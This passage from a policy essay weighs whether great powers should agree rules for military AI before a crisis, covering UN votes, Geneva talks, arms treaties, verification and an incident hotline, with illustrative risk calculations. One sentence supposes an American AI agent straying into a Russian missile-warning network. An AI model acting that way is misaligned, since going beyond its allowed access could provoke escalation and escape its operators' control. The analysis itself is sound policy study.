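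The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague after its invasion of Ukraine, so it had little opportunity to join at the start. The American withdrawal is the larger change, and it fits the Trump administration's general view of such rules. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States now seems more willing to make promises to China alone than to a large group, even though the promises it refused to make in Spain were no more binding.

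### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can only recommend action on military AI, but it decides by majority, so a great power cannot block a resolution as it can in the Security Council. Its votes are therefore a useful record of where governments stand.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later the Assembly passed a second resolution, which set up consultations in New York, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both resolutions, and Russia voted against both.

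In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a third resolution, with 156 states in favor, 5 against and 8 abstaining. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against. China abstained, as it had in 2023. A large majority of states still wants rules, but none of the three governments whose weapons matter most in a great-power crisis supported the resolution.

In December 2024 the Assembly also passed a Dutch and South Korean resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. The vote was 159 to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed in late 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and both the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control over nuclear use in two statements, so its vote suggests that it accepts the principle but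 does not want the Assembly, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons, to decide how nuclear powers should apply it.

### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which they added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. The talks work by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

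The main result so far is a list of 11 guiding principles that all the parties accepted in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to begin negotiations based on the group's draft. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate.

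The great powers object for different reasons. The United States has long argued that existing law is enough and has preferred non-binding guidance. Russia also considers existing law enough and says each state should decide what form human control takes. It wants to keep the subject in Geneva, where it has a veto.

China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its definition would cover very few of them. In a 2018 paper, it listed five features of such a weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Russia's V2U drone apparently has no radio link for an operator to call it back, yet it would probably fall outside a ban limited to weapons with all five features. State A's vessel would almost certainly fall outside it too, since A only had to fit an off switch.

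The experts' mandate ended with the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, which had to decide what should follow. No new treaty could bind any state by December, because a protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, and only for those states.

### Treaties between the United States and Russia

The United States and Russia have no agreement on military AI, but a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war covers part of the problem. It requires each country to notify the other immediately if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems that could create such a risk, or if there is an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

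If an American AI agent strayed into a Russian warning network, this agreement would require Russia to call the United States as soon as it noticed the intrusion, without first working out who was responsible. The call would give the United States a chance to find and stop its agent. But the agreement does not include China or cover conventional incidents at sea, and it depends on a state's willingness to admit that someone has broken into its most sensitive systems.

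New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, removing another source of reassurance. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year, and required regular exchanges of data and notices of missile movements. Much of this checking had ended before the treaty expired, because inspections stopped in 2020 due to the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but the two countries did not formally agree to this. Kimball writes that the Trump administration promised a new era of multilateral nuclear arms control after the treaty expired, but has failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China.

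New START gave each government reliable information about the other's forces. Although the treaty did not cover AI, this information was relevant to an AI crisis because a government that knows less is more likely to assume the worst when a warning system reports something strange. New START was also the only agreement in the table below that allowed one side to inspect the other's weapons.

| Instrument | Parties | Legal force | Coverage | Verification |
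| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, 1971 | United States, Russia | Binding | Notice of possible nuclear accidents and of interference with warning systems | None |
| New START, 2011–2026 | United States, Russia | Binding until it expired on 5 February 2026 | Number of deployed strategic nuclear weapons | Inspections until 2020; data and notices until 2023 |
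| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | All parties to the convention, including the United States, China and Russia | Not binding | Responsibility for autonomous weapons and the law that applies to them | None |
| Joint paper on nuclear responsibility, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Political promise | Human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain and France | Not binding | Testing, training and oversight of military AI | None |
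| REAIM documents, 2023–2026 | About 60 states in 2023 and 2024, 35 in 2026; no great power in 2026 | Not binding | General principles for military AI | None |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2023–2025 | Adopted by majority vote | Recommendations | Autonomous weapons, military AI, AI in nuclear command | None |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Political promise | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
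| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Political promise; no announcement that the channel is open | Risks and benefits of AI; "incidents" without a public definition | None |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | United States, China | Promised in September 2026; no announcement of a signing | Crisis communication and prevention; no public mention of AI | No public details |
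| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China, according to Bessent | No published text | Human involvement in military decisions, or only in major operations | None |

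## The argument for agreeing rules before a crisis, and the objections

The argument that great powers should agree rules for military AI before a crisis rests on five premises:

1. Military AI creates a material risk of starting or worsening a crisis between great powers.
2. Rivals find it hard to write rules or build trust during a crisis.
3. Waiting for a crisis to prompt them could be catastrophic, or could leave them more hostile.
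4. Weapons are harder to restrict once armed forces depend on them.
5. Governments can write useful rules now at a tolerable cost.

The argument fails if the risk is negligible or if nobody can write a useful rule. It could still hold without the claim about deployed weapons, because the danger of waiting for a crisis would remain a reason to act.

Advocates of agreeing rules early emphasize different reasons. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that restraints must come before countries build AI into their security systems. They thought AI was advancing too fast for restraints to develop over decades, as nuclear arms control did. Kahn, in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), wants basic guidelines set while the form of future weapons is still uncertain and states can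 influence it.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who both work at a US government laboratory, say that states must set up ways to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call for restraint before a technology takes a military form. They write that there is considerably less room for restraint once nuclear planners adopt an AI model.

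### Could AI make crises safer?

AI might reduce the danger in some crises. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI in early warning and intelligence could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time. In Blair's timeline of an American response to Russian missiles, early-warning teams take about three minutes and the president has about seven. If software cut the teams' work to one minute, the president could have nine.

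Michael Horowitz, who helped devise the proposed autonomous incidents agreement, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that extra minutes would allow slower, more careful thinking. He adds that tired or badly trained people also make deadly mistakes. Officers who distrust a reliable system may fail to recognise a false alarm that it would have caught. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* goes further, calling it irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, provided that people still make the decision.

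Nobody has yet shown these benefits in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely. He expects the danger to be greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough about a system to deploy it before it is reliable.

Early rules can be worth having even if AI does not make the world more dangerous overall. Suppose that better warning software prevented two false nuclear alarms in a decade, while armed uncrewed vessels caused three new clashes at sea. A rule for the vessels would still be worth having, and it could avoid restricting the warning software. But the benefits of AI count against very broad rules. A ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command, for example, could deprive the president of those two extra minutes.

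### Would leaders let a machine launch nuclear weapons?

In June 2026 Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, argued in AI Frontiers that no government is likely to hand control of nuclear launches to AI. An enemy could try to fool such a system with false data, and there has been no nuclear war to train it on. Political leaders also usually trust their own judgement. A president who proposed the idea would face a sceptical public, since by Singer's figures only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

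Singer adds that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. AI helps them find and hit moving targets, whereas nuclear planners choose mostly large targets in advance. He thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to promise human control because neither would have considered anything else.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree that most leaders would not automate a launch, but say that a government might if it was losing a conventional war or feared an attack would kill its leaders. It could do so to protect itself or to frighten an opponent. It could also pretend to have automated a launch, since outsiders would struggle to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

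Singer thinks authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to give up control, but Horowitz thinks some might prefer a machine because soldiers can disobey. Both assume that these leaders want control, and there is too little evidence to choose between their predictions.

Even if Singer is right about launch decisions, his article supports the premise that the risk is material. He believes AI is already making it more likely that people will start a nuclear war, partly by making governments feel less secure. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, 16 per cent of the American total of 3,700, but Singer doubts that any leader would tolerate having 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability. Governments may also misjudge each other, because it is harder to measure how well a rival's software would perform in combat than to count its ships. Rival military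 AI systems will probably clash directly for the first time in a real confrontation, without having practised against each other.

Singer also worries about fast, manoeuvring missiles that leave leaders less time to decide. He would regulate those before pursuing promises about AI and nuclear launch, which he considers symbolic. Other advocates of arms control disagree with him about which rules should come first, but this does not affect the patrol-boat case, because the machine there has no authority over nuclear weapons.

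### Writing rules during a crisis

Leaders can sometimes bargain under pressure, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962. But they had 13 days, and each knew roughly what the other had done. In the patrol-boat case, State A's commanders do not learn of the shot for 11 minutes, and State B may have fired back by then.

AI also makes trust harder to restore after an accident. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on the AI policy expert Chris Meserole, argue that a state may be unable to explain convincingly why its AI weapon failed or to guarantee that it will not fail again. A navy can remove a captain who makes an error, but if a software flaw caused the shot, every similar vessel in A's fleet may have the same flaw, and A's engineers may need weeks to find it. B would want A to promise that the failure would not happen again, but A could not honestly do so until the flaw was found.

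Agreeing rules beforehand does not ensure that anyone will use them. China had a telephone link to the Pentagon in 2023 but refused to talk about the balloon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, say the two countries can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some value in it. One of their models is the US-Chinese agreement on maritime safety talks, which did little to resolve the dispute over the 2001 collision near Hainan. Preparation therefore seems to make a useful conversation more likely, but far from certain.

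### Do governments act only after a shock?

A common objection to early rules is that governments accept limits only after something has frightened them. Events in 2026 gave this some support. Shaw and colleagues report that the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, and that negotiators had removed all language about AI from the draft.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that states should make law before a catastrophe instead of waiting for one to create the political will. Her historical examples only partly support her. States banned expanding bullets in 1899 on humanitarian grounds, but many colonial powers claimed that the ban covered only wars between European nations. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons was stronger, but it came after the gas attacks of the First World War, and states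 did not ban their production and possession until 1993.

Fear of a disaster may have some of the same effect as the disaster. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) builds on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that imagining a technology's worst consequences helps people see what they must protect. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which states signed without the prompt of a recent attack, although Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Fear was enough to produce the convention, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking it with a huge secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who might have found the programme.

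The US and China promised an AI incident channel in September 2026 without an AI crisis between them. This is another counterexample, but a weak one, because the promise is vague and sets no limits.

Even if leaders will sign only after a shock, somebody has to prepare the agreement first. Washington and Moscow set up the 1963 hotline quickly, partly because both had proposed something like it before the Cuban missile crisis. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a slower example, in which the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. States later included its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Shaw and colleagues want to start similar work on AI. In April 2026 their centre brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in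 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers later published seven principles, including meaningful human control over nuclear use.

Waiting for a shock also works only if the crisis frightens both governments enough to change their policies without starting a war or convincing either that the other cannot be trusted. The crises of 1960 and 1961 set back the nuclear test ban, so even a crisis that ends safely may delay an agreement.

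### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they recognise the harm, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma supports the claim that weapons are harder to restrict once deployed, but it also counts against writing rules early, when nobody knows which military uses of AI will prove most dangerous.

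Missiles with several independently aimed warheads show how delay in agreeing rules can do harm. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and the US-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 did not ban them. The Soviet Union soon followed. One attacking missile could then destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which made striking first more tempting. Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

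Software may be easier to change than missiles. A navy could update its vessels' software to require human approval. But it would find that change much harder to accept if it had already cut the staff who would give the approval, or if its war plans relied on vessels that keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links. Trabucco finds that attempts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

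Kahn's 2023 article suggests there may be a good moment to agree rules, between too early and too late. By 2023, AI weapons were mature enough for people to imagine realistic accidents, but states had not settled how to build or use them. CNAS (2024) warned that the window for regulation was closing fast, citing the deployment of an autonomous drone by the company Saker.

The opportunity to agree rules in advance has probably passed for AI-guided drones, since Ukraine uses thousands of Hornets a month. Armed uncrewed ships and military AI agents are at an earlier stage, and no great power has used either in a war against another. By the standard Kissinger and Allison set in 2023, part of the opportunity has already gone, because more than 100,000 people now use the Pentagon's Maven software.

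Collingridge advised choosing policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than expecting better forecasts to solve the problem. For military AI, this favours an agreement that officers review every year over a permanent treaty that depends on today's definitions. The early rules for submarine warfare show how badly a fixed rule can fit once people learn how to use a weapon.

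### Can anyone verify software?

Governments can count missiles, but Kissinger and Allison point out that the major advances in AI happen in people's minds and that its deployment is hard to observe. Fujimoto and Benz add that no existing method can establish whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. So even an inspector with full access to State A's software would not know how it would behave in a crisis, and A's own engineers might not either.

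A model's purpose is also hard to recognise. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and fixed, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Shaw and colleagues say the threat from an AI model depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it influences.

Better monitoring may not solve this. A data centre's records might let inspectors detect a forbidden training run, the process of creating a new AI model. But the same records might also show them how quickly a country could expand its computing or where its weak points are. Daley expects fear of such spying to start a cycle. The inspected state hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the inspected state more afraid.

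Daley thinks an agreement to give warning would be easier than a limit on AI. The United States and China would tell each other before training any model that needed more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres and their power supplies are fairly visible, and special chips might be able to certify how much computing they had done without revealing its details. But a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival.

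This approach would do little for the patrol boat, because its recognition software needs far less computing power than a leading language model. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary commercial work would exclude that software too. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring computing power only in military AI, where they suspect computing power is more closely linked to risk. They have not yet tested this idea, and small models would be a problem for it as well.

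Rules about how vessels behave avoid most of these difficulties because rivals can watch the vessels. Some promises may also be worth making even if nobody can check them. Schwartz and Horowitz say compliance with a ban on automated nuclear launch would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, to verify. But they say a government would face worse consequences for breaking the ban if it had made a formal public promise, especially if each country also wrote the promise into its own law. Those consequences would deter only a government that thinks it might be caught.

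### Would China cheat and gain?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an agreement in order to break it. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect American law to make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China did not. They also think that China is behind in advanced models and chips, and that a rule slowing everybody down would therefore help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements as precedents. They add that a country that obeys a ban learns less about the banned weapons than one that secretly builds them.

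Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and the people who design them, while the United States develops AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the United States and its allies will control these supplies for another five to ten years.

Their own examples suggest this policy is also hard to enforce. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the American advantage will last only five to ten years, Washington may also get better terms by negotiating now.

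The objection that a rival might cheat is fairly strong against a limit on AI development, because secret cheating could bring a large advantage. It is much weaker against a hotline. If China promised to answer and then did not, the United States would be little worse off than without the promise. A promise to hold fire for 20 minutes falls in between, since it could help an attacker.

CNAS acknowledges China's poor record of keeping agreements, including one on cybersecurity in 2015, but denies that talking to Beijing means giving in to it. Talks can strengthen deterrence because the United States can use them to tell a rival how it would respond to particular acts. Chinese commentary on the 2026 talks showed suspicion of the United States, too. Such suspicion makes it hard to agree on a limit to AI development, but a faulty machine could kill sailors in either navy whichever country is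 ahead in AI, so both have reason to guard against it.

### Which objections apply to a hotline

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make AI military crises less likely from preparations that reduce the harm if one occurs. A treaty limiting AI weapons is mainly meant to prevent crises, while a hotline prepares for them. Most of the objections are much stronger against the treaty:

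| Objection | Against a treaty limiting AI weapons | Against an incident hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can also make crises safer | Applies if the treaty restricts warning software | Does not apply |
| Leaders would not automate nuclear launch anyway | Applies to a ban on automated launch | Does not apply |
| Governments act only after a shock | Strong | Weak, since the United States and China have already promised a channel |
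| Early rules may fit badly | Strong, because treaties are hard to amend | Weak, because officials can change procedures |
| Nobody can verify software | Strong | Applies only to the evidence sent after an accident |
| China would cheat and gain | Strong | Weak, because ignoring a call gains it little |

Fujimoto and Benz accept much of this. They write that it may be too early for arms control on AI and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

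A hotline call may go unanswered, and an attacker could use the line to lie. Commanders might also send armed machines closer to a rival's ships if they believed a phone call could fix any mistake. Horowitz warns that sharing information about AI systems could reveal what they can do or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. He would prefer sharing methods that improve safety without improving performance, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, but says it is unclear how this would work for AI.

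### When is it worth acting now?

How soon to act depends on how much harm a crisis would do, how much the rule would help, what drawbacks it would have and how much governments could learn by waiting. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a serious AI-related crisis between great powers is a constant 3 per cent a year. The chance of at least one in ten years is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a rule cut the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the ten-year chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

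The rule therefore lowers the ten-year chance by about 8 percentage points. If a serious crisis does 100 units of harm on average, counting both those that end quietly and the few that end in war, the rule is worth adopting if it costs less than about 8 units. That answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Yearly chance without the rule | Yearly chance with the rule | Harm of a crisis | Highest cost worth paying over ten years |
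| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 2% | 100 | 8.0 |
| 3% | 2.9% | 100 | 0.8 |
| 0.3% | 0.2% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 2% | 10 | 0.8 |

A hotline that cost 0.1 units would be worth having in all four cases, while a treaty that cost 3 units would be worth having only in the first. Governments can therefore justify a cheap measure without first agreeing on how large the risk is. Even if a hotline prevented no crises, it could be worthwhile by making them less harmful. Reducing the average harm of a crisis from 100 units to 80 would save about 5 units over the ten years.

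Waiting could still be sensible if it led to a better rule. Suppose that three years of study would produce one that cut the yearly chance to 1.5 per cent:

| Policy | Chance of at least one serious crisis in ten years |
| --- | --- |
| No rule | 26.3% |
| Wait three years, then adopt the ordinary rule | 20.8% |
| Adopt the ordinary rule now and keep it | 18.3% |
| Wait three years, then adopt the better rule | 17.9% |
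| Adopt the ordinary rule now and replace it with the better one after three years | 15.3% |

Adopting the ordinary rule now and improving it later is the safest option. Waiting for the better rule is slightly safer than adopting the ordinary one and never changing it. With these numbers, and ignoring any drawbacks of the early rule, waiting is the best choice only if the chance that the early rule would prevent the improvement is above about 87 per cent. If those drawbacks amounted to 1 unit, the threshold would fall to about 53 per cent. The risk of blocking a later improvement is a serious concern for a treaty that took years to negotiate, but a much smaller one for a procedure that two duty officers could revise at their next meeting.

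Governments may also learn less from waiting than they hope. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in numerical estimates of escalation. It attributes this mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works, including its most likely pathways and whether leaders could control it after the first use of a nuclear weapon. Three more years without a crisis would probably not settle these disagreements.

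The closest real estimates concern nuclear war in general. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and how much a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would help:

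| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such a catastrophe before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction in that risk from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that states adopt the network | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption with $500 million of funding | 25% | 18% |

Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the network's value. By the experts' figures, the network would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points, equivalent to saving at least 125,000 lives on average. The superforecasters' figures imply at least 15,000. Spending $500 million to make adoption more likely would cost about $40,000 per life saved by the experts' figures and about $420,000 by the superforecasters'. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules.

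A US-Chinese channel for AI incidents would help much less, because it would cover only two countries and one source of danger. If it brought a tenth of the benefit for the same money, it would cost about $400,000 or $4.2 million per life saved, still well below that figure. However, the survey included very few people from East Asia, and nobody can check these forecasts against past nuclear wars.
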